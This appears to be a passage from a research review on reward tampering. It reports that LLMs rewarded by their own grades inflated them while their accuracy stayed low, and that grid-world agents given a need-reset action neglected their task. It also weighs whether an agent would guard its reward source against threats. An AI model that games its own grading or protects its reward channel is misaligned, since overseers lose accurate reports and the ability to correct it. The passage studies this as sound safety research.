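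- In Honest, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score.
- In Selfgrade, the model's own grade was the reward.

Honest and Selfgrade use the same self-grading instructions, so comparing them separates the effect of controlling the reward from ordinary overconfidence. Each model trained for 500 rounds on 100 examples, and each update depended on that round's reward.

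When Llama graded its own summaries for reward (the Selfgrade condition), its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation (the average grade minus the average accuracy) for summaries was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest, so much of it was overconfidence, and control of the reward added roughly 0.37. For film reviews, where the correct answer is clearer, inflation in Selfgrade was only about 0.20.

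Llama mostly abandoned its tasks, but Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but accuracy earned no reward in Selfgrade. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do arithmetic and the training didn't remove the skill.

The experiment meets one of the four conditions for separating the views. The models controlled their reward, but each round rewarded a single response, so they had no long future to protect. Nobody threatened to take the grading away, and the models could not have prevented it, because they could only write an answer and a grade.

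Africa and Ting's theory makes the same simplification. They assume that an action with the maximum reward of 1 is available in every state, while honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. The agent therefore loses at least 1 − r by taking an honest step, whatever the discount factor. This explains why the agent would always inflate its grade. But because nobody can remove the inflating action, the theory leaves out any need to guard it.

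### Agents that could satisfy their own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested agents over longer runs. The agents had up to 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They earned reward for finishing and for relieving three simulated needs: to explore, to grasp objects and to open doors. In some runs, one action reset all three needs to zero.

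The agent could earn at most 0.75 of this extra reward in an episode. Each need started at 0.5, so their combined drive, the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. The agent earned reward whenever the drive fell and lost it whenever the drive rose, so the intermediate terms cancel, as they do with the potentials used to fix the bicycle's loop.

Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only two with it. The agents with the reset kept their needs low and rarely reached the goal, as the self-limiting view would suggest, but they did not go idle. They chose among their seven actions almost at random. Depending on the settings, they used the reset in 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for a completely random agent.

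The agents' total discounted reward was about 0.7, less than half of what they could have received by resetting their needs once or twice and also finishing the task. Metoyer therefore interprets the result as a failure to learn. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, all 20 agents in that test learned the task.

The experiment shows that an agent can neglect its task for reasons that neither view describes. But it doesn't distinguish between the two views, because nothing threatened the reset action.

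| Evidence | Long horizon | Control of reward | Visible threat | Means to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogued loops and stalls | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Africa and Ting | No | Yes | No | No |
| Metoyer | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Ring and Orseau's second setting (theory only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the environment |

Metoyer's grid world would need only modest changes to meet all four conditions. It already has a door that the agent can close, so researchers could add a character that comes through the door and disables the reset action.
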